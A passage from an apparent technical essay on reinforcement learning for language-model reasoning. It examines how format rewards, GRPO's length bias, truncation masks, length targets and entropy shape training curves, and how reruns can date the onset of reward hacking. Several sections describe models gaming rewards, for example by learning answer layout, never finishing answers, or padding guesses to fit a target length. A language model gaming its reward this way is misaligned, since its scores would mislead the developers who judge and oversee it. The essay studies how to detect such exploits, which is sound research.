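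The curve under the strict rule is flat because the format reward has no effect on the update when no answer in a group satisfies the rule. A flat format curve may therefore come from a model that puts its tags in roughly the right places but gets a line break wrong.

GRPO's normalization may help explain why the weight was hard to choose. In a group where every answer is wrong, the answers differ only in format, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Two well-formatted answers out of eight get an advantage of +1.73 whether the format reward is worth 1 or 0.2. The weight matters only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. So on problems the model can't solve, the update trains layout at full strength however little the team meant to pay for it, and that is where one would expect format gaming to start. (This does not apply to runs that switch off the scaling, which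 lewtun also tried.)

The logbook also records a bug that inflated the accuracy curve. The reward function failed to parse plain reference answers such as "6", and it gave full marks to any answer when it could not parse the reference. The model could not exploit this, because the accuracy reward on those problems didn't depend on what it wrote. In runs that also rewarded format, the model could learn only format from those problems.

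In the last entry, rewards kept rising while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose and then fell. An exploit would produce this pattern, but lewtun suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier problems helped, and with the problem set from DAPO, rewards and test scores improved together. An exploit is therefore unlikely, though the logbook doesn't include a systematic reading of the answers from the declining run.

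### When learning a format passes for learning to reason

A base model may solve a problem and still score zero because it did not put the answer where the grading program searches for it. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but boxes its answer only half the time, whether or not the answer is right, so it scores 30%. If training teaches it to box 95% of its answers and nothing else, the score rises to 57%, which looks like a large gain in reasoning on the training curve.

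Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the starting score depends on the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. They tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template, with thinking and answer tags | 7.9 | 0.0 |
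| Qwen-Math template, which asks for a box | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached about 40%. The R1 run gained about 32 points from its starting point, while the run without a template gained about 7. Most of the R1 run's gain therefore came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. They conclude that researchers should be more conservative about the gains they credit to pure reinforcement learning.

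They also found that, with the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gave the best final score and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test questions. The model is unlikely to have learned competition mathematics from grade-school problems, so the training more likely made it use what it already knew.

The result may be particular to Qwen. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question posed without a template, whereas the Llama and DeepSeek base models did better with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers. Dating an exploit therefore requires a baseline from the starting model under the exact template used in training. A baseline taken with another template could make an exploit seem to begin at step 1, or hide a real onset.

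Published baselines vary a great deal for the same reason. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Liu and colleagues report 0.0% with the R1 template, 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template and 69.0% with the bare question, while Zeng and colleagues report 63.6%. After training, Zeng and colleagues' model scores 80.2%, which is 16.6 points above their own baseline and 11.2 above the 69.0% baseline, though the two teams' evaluation settings also differ in other ways.

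In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers against official or standardized scores for the same base models. Most of the papers reported baselines that were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. Chandak and colleagues list answer format and parsing among the likely causes, along with sampling temperature and token limits. They compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so they could not determine how much each cause contributed. That would require the models' individual answers, which they ask future papers to release.

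*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much format contributes to the score gains of several released models. Lyu sampled answers from base models and the models trained from them, then scored the same text twice. The first scoring used answer extractors copied from public code, some of which read only boxed answers. The second used one fixed extractor that reads both boxed and plain-text answers. Any gain that appears only in the first scoring comes from where the model wrote its answer.

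On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four 7B models from the SimpleRL releases gained an average of 22.5 points when scored with the copied extractors, but only 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Both averages cover only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain and enough answers that the fixed extractor could read. In these comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The share falls to 75% when every comparison with a non-zero reported gain is pooled. It was 77% when language models, instead of the fixed extractor, read a sample of the answers behind the 82% figure. The models' training rewarded only mathematics, so they carried the habit of boxing their answers over to these tests.

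However, the extractors that read only the box showed a format gain close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K, which contain the kind of problem that training curves usually track. Both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all the answers that the fixed extractor could read. For a 32B model trained with DAPO, the format share of the gain on the non-mathematical tests was 2.1%, with a wide margin of error. So the 82% doesn't apply to reasoning gains in general. Lyu also warns that it doesn't estimate the format share in SimpleRL-Zoo's published results, which used a different prompt and a more tolerant extractor.

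Lyu compares only the start and end of each run, which shows how much changed but not when. Work that Lyu cites suggests the change can come early. Xiaomi's researchers observed that their MiMo model mainly learned to adapt to the answer extractor during the first reinforcement learning steps. Du and colleagues (2026) scored checkpoints with both a strict rule, which counts an answer only if it is in the trained format, and a lenient one. Accuracy rose far more under the strict rule.

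### Separate and summed rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* adds its accuracy reward and its format reward with equal weight, and *Beyond Correctness* (2026) still defines the usual RLVR reward as a weighted sum of the two. Training on a sum does no harm to the record as long as the team logs each part, as Open R1 did. If it publishes only the total, two very different runs can produce the same curve. Here are two imaginary runs with DeepSeek's weighting, in which an answer can count as correct only if it is well formatted:

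| | Well formatted | Correct | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 30% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Run A, step 200 | 100% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Run B, step 200 | 65% | 55% | 1.20 |

The summed reward curve doesn't show that run A learned only the layout while run B learned mostly to solve problems. If a team also publishes an accuracy curve for the same rollouts, readers can subtract it from the total to get the part that came from format. Teams often plot accuracy on a separate test set instead, as *Logic-RL* does, and subtracting that curve gives at best a rough estimate.

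When a run logs format and correctness separately, subtracting the share of correct answers from the share of well-formatted answers at each step gives the share that earned the format reward but got the problem wrong. This share climbs from 10% to 80% in run A and stays at 10% in run B. The curves can show format gaming no earlier than the step where this share starts to climb.

That date is provisional, because the difference also includes wrong answers that follow real reasoning. It would climb in the same way whether the model began putting its real but failed attempts in the proper format or began writing a stock phrase and guessing. The difference can also miss gaming. If the model skips the reasoning and still gets the answer right, it earns both rewards, and neither curve shows that the thinking section is empty. Settling either case requires reading the rollouts around that step,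 or at least logging how much text the model puts between the thinking tags.

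## Response length in the training curves

Response length can be measured with just a token count. Zeng and colleagues complain that analyses of zero RL focus mainly on response length and accuracy. Answers can grow longer because of a quirk of the loss function or because they fail to stop. But Liu and colleagues note that people frequently take longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work, as they did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers grew throughout training.

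### How the GRPO loss favors long wrong answers

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Without the clipping, answer i contributes

(1/G) × (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ ratioᵢ,ₜ × Aᵢ

where G is the number of answers in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens, Aᵢ is its advantage, and the ratio compares each token's new probability with its old one. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token gets a push of Aᵢ / (G × |oᵢ|).

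In the earlier example of 2 correct answers out of 8, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Ignoring the common factor 1/G, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −0.00116 per token and one of 5,000 tokens gets −0.000116, so the update penalizes each token of the shorter answer ten times as much.

A model that has made a mistake after 400 tokens might state its result and finish with a wrong answer at 500 tokens, or start over and finish with a wrong answer at 5,000. The update makes both choices less likely, but it penalizes stopping ten times as much per token, so the model drifts toward starting over. Among correct answers, the bias favors shorter ones. With an advantage of +1.73, a correct answer of 500 tokens gains 0.00346 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens gains a tenth of that. Liu and colleagues, who describe this bias in their critique of R1-Zero-like training, therefore expect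 it to shorten correct answers and lengthen wrong ones.

The average response length may rise, fall or stay flat, depending on how many answers are wrong. Separate curves for correct and wrong answers would be much more informative than the single average most teams plot.

Liu and colleagues tested a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Wrong answers no longer kept getting longer, and the model reasoned as well as before. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the length term. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the growth to wrong answers. In that paper, a fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than when it learned from correct answers alone.

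The effect can be small early in a run. *R²PO* (2026) compares a base model with the same model after 100 steps of GRPO, using 100 problems from GSM8K. The average length of wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at about 212. The bias would produce this pattern, but a 5% change on so few problems could be noise.

The average length of wrong answers could also rise because the model gets different problems wrong. Suppose a model fails 20 easy problems, writing 200 tokens on each, and 20 hard ones, writing 360 on each. Its wrong answers average 280 tokens. If training teaches it to solve half of the easy problems, that average rises to 307, even though the model writes no more than before on any problem it still fails. To rule this out, one would have to compare lengths on problems the model fails both before and after training, which requires the individual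 answers.

### Which runs removed the bias

DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo, Skywork-OR1 and INTELLECT-2 all replaced the division by each answer's own length with a token-level loss, so the bias from that division can't explain longer answers in these runs. Nine of the ten models in SimpleRL-Zoo still wrote notably longer answers by the end of training.

A weaker form of the bias may remain, however. DAPO's loss, as *UloRL* (2025) restates it, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and Zeng and colleagues give the same formula. Suppose a group has eight answers, seven of them 500 tokens long and the eighth wrong. If the wrong answer also has 500 tokens, the divisor is 4,000. If it has 5,000, the divisor is 8,500, and its penalty per token is smaller by a factor of 2.1, compared with 10 under the original loss. By contrast, He and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the training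 batch, which one long answer hardly changes.

Open-Reasoner-Zero used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose formula does not divide by response length and so does not have the length bias. However, Liu and colleagues found that all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, do divide by it. They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sample fills a context of the same fixed length. The bias may therefore have contributed to the growth in Open-Reasoner-Zero's answers. Since implementations can differ from the formula, the way to check whether a run had the bias is to read the loss function in its code.

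### Longer answers and answers that never stop

Every run sets a limit on how many tokens an answer can have, and the software cuts off anything longer. Zeng and colleagues therefore track two quantities besides average length. The truncation rate (their "clip ratio") is the share of answers that hit the limit. The average stopped length covers only answers that end normally. If c is the truncation rate, L the limit and s the stopped length, then

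average length = c × L + (1 − c) × s

Here are two imaginary runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

| | Truncation rate | Stopped length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 2% | 600 | 748 |
| Run A, later | 12% | 600 | 1,488 |
| Run B, later | 2% | 1,355 | 1,488 |

Average response length doubles in both run A and run B. In run A, the answers that end normally have not become longer, but six times as many answers as before never end. In run B, the model writes more before it stops.

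Most SimpleRL-Zoo models resembled run B: their truncation rates stayed below 5% while their stopped lengths rose steadily. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 iterations, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 11.3 to 29.2 over the whole run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 37.2 to 59.5 even though it was the only model whose responses didn't get notably longer.

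Mistral-7B had a high truncation rate, and the length of its untruncated answers fluctuated widely. When Zeng and colleagues read its answers, they found gibberish in a mix of languages, which the average length curve alone would not have shown.

The gibberish probably wasn't an exploit. An answer that reaches the length limit before giving a result normally gets no reward, and the token-level loss gives the model little incentive to write more. Yet Mistral-7B's average score rose from 5.3 to 18.6, mostly because its GSM8K score rose from 21.2 to 75.0. Perhaps the model often boxed a correct answer and then failed to stop, and a lenient verifier might still have accepted it. Checking this would require the saved answers, since the curves don't show it.

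The difficulty of the training problems also affects length. On the hardest of three datasets, Mistral-7B's answers became much longer without becoming more accurate, which Zeng and colleagues describe as training collapse. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote less as the problems got easier, and its accuracy fell too. The same recipe can therefore produce opposite length curves, depending on how well the problems suit the model.

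Zeng and colleagues measured truncation and stopped length every five steps, so readers can date a large change in their plots to within five steps. A small change is harder to date because some of the benchmarks have few problems. AIME 2024, for example, has 30. If the model answers each problem once and the six benchmarks count equally, one extra truncated answer on AIME raises the average truncation rate by more than half a percentage point.

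### Repetition and the critic

Hu and colleagues report that reward and response length increased steadily at all four model sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero, although the 32B model's length fluctuated noticeably. They also find that correct answers containing at least one of five reflective expressions, such as "wait" or "however", were consistently longer than the overall average. This is weak evidence that reflection accounts for the growth in length, because a longer answer is more likely to include a word like "however" whether or not the model is checking its work.

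For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained the 7B model with GRPO. At around step 240, its reward suddenly became unstable and its truncation rate and repetition score both surged to 1.0, meaning that nearly every answer was looping until it hit the length limit. The PPO run stayed stable. Length exploitation probably doesn't explain the final state, since answers that never reach a result can hardly earn reward. The length bias may still have contributed to the collapse if their version of GRPO divided the loss by each answer's length, but they don't test this.

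Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its critic. In one example, a model calculates that the expected number of adjacent red and black cards is 1352/51, then repeats the fraction over and over. The critic assigns lower values to the repetition than to the coherent text before it, which they argue lets PPO penalize repetition more precisely. They also find that, for most of the run, PPO gave repetitive tokens lower advantages than GRPO would have given them.

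The measurement is useful, but the explanation is doubtful. With their settings, the advantage of a token is

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the final reward (0 or 1) and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate just before the token. Suppose the critic estimates 0.6 during coherent reasoning and 0.1 once the loop has begun. If the answer earns nothing, the coherent tokens get −0.6 and the repeated ones only −0.1. If the answer earns the reward, the coherent tokens get +0.4 and the repeated ones +0.9. For a given reward, a lower value therefore makes the advantage of repetition higher. The difference from GRPO probably has another source. One candidate is groups in which every answer fails, since GRPO gives all their tokens an advantage of zero while PPO's formula still gives a negative one.

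The critic's low values for repetition are some evidence against a reward exploit, because they suggest that loops usually received no reward in this run. A critic learns to predict reward, so it would assign high values to repetition if repetition were rewarded. For the same reason, a critic can't reliably detect bad text in general. If a verifier accepted a lone bracket as correct, a well-trained critic would assign the bracket a high value.

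PPO's discount factor can also shorten answers, because it gives a reward less weight the more tokens away it is. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.61 from 500 tokens away but less than 0.01 from 5,000 tokens away. Hu and colleagues set the factor to 1 and warn that a lower value leads the model to end its answers too early. An outsider can check the discount factor in a run's code before attributing a drop in length to something the model learned.

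### Penalties at the length limit

A truncated answer usually has no final result, so the verifier gives it zero even if the reasoning was sound. ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR argue that this adds noise to DAPO's training because it punishes good reasoning for being long. They first tried excluding truncated answers from the loss, which they call Overlong Filtering. They also proposed Soft Overlong Punishment, which adds a penalty to the correctness reward once an answer exceeds a set length and increases the penalty as the answer gets longer.

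If the model learns to finish a little sooner, the total reward can then rise without any gain in correctness, as it can with a summed format reward.

He et al. examined truncation in more detail while training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Unlike the zero RL models, it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to write long reasoning. In the first stage, they limited answers to 8,000 tokens, and about 40% initially hit the limit. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, but accuracy among the answers that ended normally fell sharply before starting to recover slightly.

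The two trends are compatible because overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If 60% finish and 70% of these are correct, the reward is 42%. If 90% finish and 60% of these are correct, the reward is 54%. He and colleagues conclude that the early gain came mainly from fewer truncated answers. (The falling accuracy among finished answers doesn't have to mean that the model got worse at anything. Hard problems probably take more tokens, so once they fit within the limit, more wrong answers join the finished group.)

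With a 32,000-token limit, the model's answers averaged about 5,400 tokens after the first stage, down from 12,500. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same. The model had learned to write less because the reward favored shorter answers, even though they were no more accurate at that limit. This fits the definition of length exploitation, but He and colleagues wanted more efficient answers and considered the result a success.

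In a related experiment, the limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at step 540, and both answer length and AIME accuracy immediately began to rise. Someone without the training schedule could easily mistake the increase in length for the start of an exploit.

### When running out of room is better than being wrong

He and colleagues also tested whether they should stop penalizing truncated answers. They compared three treatments of the same 7B starting model:

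- With no mask, truncated answers count as wrong.
- With a mask after the calculation, truncated answers still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, but the software then sets their own advantages to zero.
- With a mask before the calculation, the software removes truncated answers and computes advantages from the remaining ones.

Take a group of eight answers in which two are correct, two are wrong and four run out of room. The advantages are:

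| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask after | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Mask before | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

If unfinished answers are masked before the advantages are calculated, a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1 and an unfinished one gets none, so a model that is likely to fail at a problem does better by never finishing. The advantages of the finished answers also add up to zero, so they don't favor finishing overall. If the mask is applied after the calculation, those advantages add up to about +2.3, which favors finishing.

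The results fit this arithmetic. When the mask was applied before the calculation, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but the truncation rate climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking". Applying the mask after the calculation gave intermediate results. Neither mask improved accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, so they used no mask in the final recipe. They suggest that masking before the calculation may have failed to help partly because it left fewer answers to learn from.

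This case matters for dating exploits because reward fell as the exploit developed. The model exploited the loss, which did not penalize unfinished answers, even though the verifier scored them zero. The clearest sign was the truncation rate. Looking only for a suspicious surge in reward would miss the exploit, and plotting accuracy only for finished answers would show an improvement.

### Paying for a target length

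INTELLECT-2 rewarded length openly. Jaghouar and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose how long the model thinks, so each training prompt asked for a particular number of tokens. The total reward was

r_total = r_task − α × |l_target − l_y|

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, l_y is the actual length, and α is 0.0003. For a target of 10,000 tokens, this gives:

| Answer | Length | Total reward |
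|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 8,000 | 0.4 |
| Correct | 5,000 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | 0.0 |

A correct answer that misses the target length by more than 3,333 tokens earns less reward than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems at its natural length, and none when it makes its answers fit the target. It still earns more reward by fitting the target if its natural length is off by more than 2,333 tokens on average. The easiest way to fit the target might be to pad a guess with filler.

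GRPO's normalization strengthens the length incentive on hard problems. As with Open R1's format reward, the small weight α cancels when all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong, or all are correct, because their rewards then differ only in the length term. If Jaghouar and colleagues applied their filter, which keeps groups with mixed results, to the total reward, slight differences in length would let nearly every group through. Prompts whose answers all exploited the same verifier flaw would then stay in the batch.

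The published curves show no sign that the model sacrificed correctness to meet its length targets. Jaghouar and colleagues plot the task reward and the length penalty separately for the main run and for a second run with shorter targets of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. In both, the task reward rose significantly while the length penalty fell slowly, much more slowly than in their trials with smaller models. Neither run lasted long enough for the model to learn to keep to its targets. If the model had been padding guesses to fit the targets, the length penalty should have fallen quickly while the task reward stagnated or declined.

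That argument holds for the run as a whole, but the model could still have padded its answers on a small group of hard problems, where it had little task reward to lose, while improving on the rest. The curves are also moving averages over 10 steps, so a sudden change is spread over about 10 steps and its onset is harder to date.

A plot of each answer's length against its target length, with correct and wrong answers shown separately, would be more useful than average length alone, which depends partly on the targets in the prompts. Padded guesses would appear in the plot as wrong answers with lengths close to the target.

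### Entropy and collapse

Many teams also plot entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so its groups contain little variety to learn from.

An exploit could lower or raise entropy. Entropy would be very low if a model had learned to answer everything with a lone bracket, and might be high if it filled its answers with random text. But both low and high entropy also appear in runs with no sign of an exploit.

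In INTELLECT-2's preliminary runs, entropy fell at first and began to rise again after about 150 steps. Soon afterwards the model collapsed, and Jaghouar and colleagues saw this in all of those runs. Gradient norms, which measure the size of the updates, also tended to grow before the worst failures, especially in larger models. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model delayed the collapse but slowed learning. (They also report a rising "clip ratio", but they use the term for tokens whose probabilities change too much in one update, which has nothing to do with truncated answers.)

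Jaghouar and colleagues treat these failures as numerical instability and don't link them to the verifier. In another of their tests, a 1.5B model's reward collapsed when they used torch.compile, a tool that speeds up training code, while the same setup without it remained stable over 1,200 steps. They suspect that a single faulty routine generated by the tool caused the collapse. On a reward curve, the effect of a bug like this could look much like that of a model finding a harmful strategy.

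He and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which entropy falls too quickly. Their experiments with the 7B starting model and related models identify several causes:

- Making two or four updates from each batch of answers, instead of one, drove entropy close to zero within a few steps and hurt test scores. Smaller batches with a single update each did not have this effect, so the likely cause is learning from answers that an older version of the model wrote.
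- Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made the answers less varied, and entropy either started out extremely low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps.
- Adding a bonus for high entropy was hard to tune. With a weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero, but with weights of 0.0005 or more it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed.
- Changing only the dataset reversed the trend. With the same bonus and other settings, entropy declined steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another.

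None of these experiments changed the verifier, so a rise or fall in entropy is weak evidence about whether a model has begun to exploit it. Such a change is still a good reason to inspect the answers from that part of the run. Falling entropy with rising reward is also inconclusive, because a model would show both if it had found one reliable way either to solve the problems or to fool the verifier.

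An exploit can also go unnoticed when the entropy curve is flat. For the released Skywork models, He and colleagues automatically increased the weight of the entropy bonus when entropy fell below 0.2 and reduced it when entropy rose above that level. This kept the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B mostly at or above the target, so the curve could have failed to show a drop caused by an exploit. Plotting the bonus weight would be more useful, since the weight would have to rise to counteract the drop.

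## Rerunning a recipe from its code and data

A sudden change in a length or entropy curve shows an outsider where to look, but the answers from that part of the run are missing. Most of the projects did publish their code and training problems, though. Anyone with enough GPUs can run such a recipe again and save what the original team did not release: every rollout, frequent checkpoints and the optimizer state. A rerun can also log a second, more trustworthy score at every step. (In the runs that *Countdown-Code* describes, cheating set in where that second score leveled off or fell.)

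Researchers can then repeat the run with one change, such as a different verifier, and compare the results. The comparison is useful only if repeating the run without changes would give similar results.

### How closely reruns have matched

AReaL (2025), a project that develops an open training system, applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-7B using the training problems from Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its scores, in percent, were close to the original's at the same step:

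| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, step 150 | about 77 | about 15 |
| AReaL on Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems, step 150 | 77.3 | 13.9 |
| AReaL on DeepScaleR's problems, step 150 | 75.9 | 13.9 |

The gap of about 1.1 points on AIME could be sampling noise, since the standard error for 30 problems with 32 answers each is up to 1.1 points. But training on a different set of problems (last row) led to nearly the same scores, so two runs can agree on these benchmarks without having learned in the same way.

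AReaL also followed DeepScaleR's recipe for a 1.5B model, which raises the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. The final model scored 88.0 on MATH-500, against 87.8 for the official model. It scored 2.9 points lower than the official model on AIME 2024 and 7.6 points higher on AMC 2023. Its answers became shorter in the first stage of training and longer in the next two. He et al. saw the same pattern in their Skywork runs, so it seems to result from the schedule of limits and to recur across teams and software.

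Before training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated DeepScaleR's training of the same 1.5B model with answers limited to 2,048 tokens. They compared a synchronous run, in which the newest version of the model wrote every answer, with runs whose answers came from versions up to four steps old. The reward curves matched, which is good evidence that a short delay does not slow learning. However, matching curves don't show whether the models earned their reward in the same way.

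### What pushes two runs apart

A small software choice can make training collapse. Jaghouar and colleagues saw this with torch.compile at every model size they tried and turned it off throughout their code. An outsider who reruns a recipe with a newer version of a library could introduce a similar fault, or remove one that shaped the original run.

Smaller numerical differences are always present. Most systems use one program to write the answers and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the differences to the precision of the numbers, the low-level routines and the order in which the programs add numbers. Order matters because computers round after each addition. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding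 the two ones first gives 258.

As *FP8-RL* (2026) explains, the mismatch means the answers come from a slightly different model than the one the update assumes, which can destabilize training. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from vLLM, a popular text-generation program, too unstable to use, so they recomputed them on the training cluster. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, another 16-bit format with coarser rounding, and found that the BF16 mismatch grows with answer length. If every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 5,000-token answer would be off by a factor of about 148. Real errors partly cancel, but one different token early in an answer can still change the rest of the answer and its reward.

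Rerunning a recipe can give different results even for small models on ordinary processors. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), rebuilding a starting model with a different version of the numerical libraries shifted its measurements by up to about 0.02. For an exploit rate, that is as large as a rise from 1% to 3%.

Results can also vary with the seed, which fixes a program's random choices. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to locate items on a screen, and the seed determined which 8,000 prompts a run used, their order and the sampling of answers. Three runs from the same checkpoint with different seeds ended within 0.9 points of each other on every test.

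Final scores in mathematics are similarly stable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that the average score on six benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across three GRPO runs, at both 1.5B and 7B. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs had average scores between 49.5 and 50.2, although their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. Scores on other tasks can vary more. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents to respond while information is still arriving, reports 72 ± 12% for three GRPO runs on one of its tests.

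Runs with similar final scores can also take different paths. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares two seeds of a 200-step run on GSM8K. One peaked at step 150 and finished 3.3 points lower, while the other peaked at the last step. Out of 256 answers, the number that contributed to the update fell from 184 to 144 with one seed and rose from 112 to 168 with the other.

### Whose onset a rerun dates

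The onset of an exploit is likely to vary more between reruns than the final score, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the model first produces it, which may happen only by a rare accident. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in 100,000 answers and the run samples 512 answers per step. If that rate stays constant, the first example appears after 195 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 195 steps.

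Deng and colleagues measured this variation in coding tasks with known loopholes. They trained a 4B model ten times on each of eight recipes and repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 23.5% on average, or about 70 steps for an onset at step 300. They measured onset at a 50% threshold, so the first detectable rise, which comes earlier, could vary by a different amount.

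The order of the prompts also matters. Deng and colleagues rearranged the same set of tasks and found schedules under which training ran 96.6% longer before hacking took over. A project that releases its problems but not their order therefore omits a factor that can roughly double the time to onset.

A rerun's onset step applies to the original run only if the onset step is stable across seeds, and checking that takes several reruns. If the original was a typical run of the same recipe, its onset has an (n − 1)/(n + 1) chance of falling between the earliest and latest onsets in n reruns, whatever the distribution of onsets. That chance is 67% for five reruns and 90% for nineteen. It is lower if the team tried several seeds and published the run that looked healthiest.

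Few outsiders can afford nineteen reruns of a large model. AReaL reports that 40 hours is enough to train its 1.5B model well, and its experiments ran on 128 GPUs. If one run used all of them for that long, it took about 5,100 GPU-hours. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, with models of 0.6B and 4B, took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total. For large models, testing whether an exploit appears at all, and what it depends on, is more realistic than recovering the step at which it began in the original run.

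### Replacing the reward

Reruns are most useful for questions of the second kind, because researchers can replace the reward and leave everything else alone. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps under five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Change in points |
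|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Anything in the answer box | +13.8 |

Most other model families did not benefit this way. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with the ground-truth reward, and the Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one.

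Shao and colleagues found that much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although nothing executed it. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps. With the random reward, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%.

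They also tested whether the code caused the improvement. Making every answer begin with a statement that it would use Python raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. When they changed the format reward so that answers containing Python earned nothing, training with that reward no longer improved the model.

The use of Python rose above its starting rate even though no reward favored it, so anyone who mistook it for an exploit would have dated the onset to the first few steps. A rerun with a random reward is therefore a useful control. If a stock phrase also becomes more common under the random reward, its rise under the real verifier isn't evidence of a flaw in the verifier. If it becomes common only under the real verifier, the next test is to repair the suspected flaw and rerun the training. The phrase should then stay rare if the flaw caused its rise.

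### The dispute over random rewards

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak and colleagues include *Spurious Rewards* among the seven papers they checked against standardized baselines. With the random reward, the model ended at 70.8%. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same model before this training when they prompted it with only the question. Against that baseline, the random reward adds 1.8 points and the ground-truth reward adds 9.5, though the two teams' evaluation settings differ. The higher baseline shrinks the gain but doesn't explain how a random reward could improve the model's answers at all.

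Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had already memorized problems from the test. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed no problem exactly on a benchmark released after the model. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers ruined it.

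Memorization explains why there was something to recover, but not how a random reward could bring it out. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping does this. With a clip range of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only stop decreases. Over many random rewards, the token tends to become more likely. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects roughly balance. Clipping would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract that Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026 gives clipping bias as the explanation.

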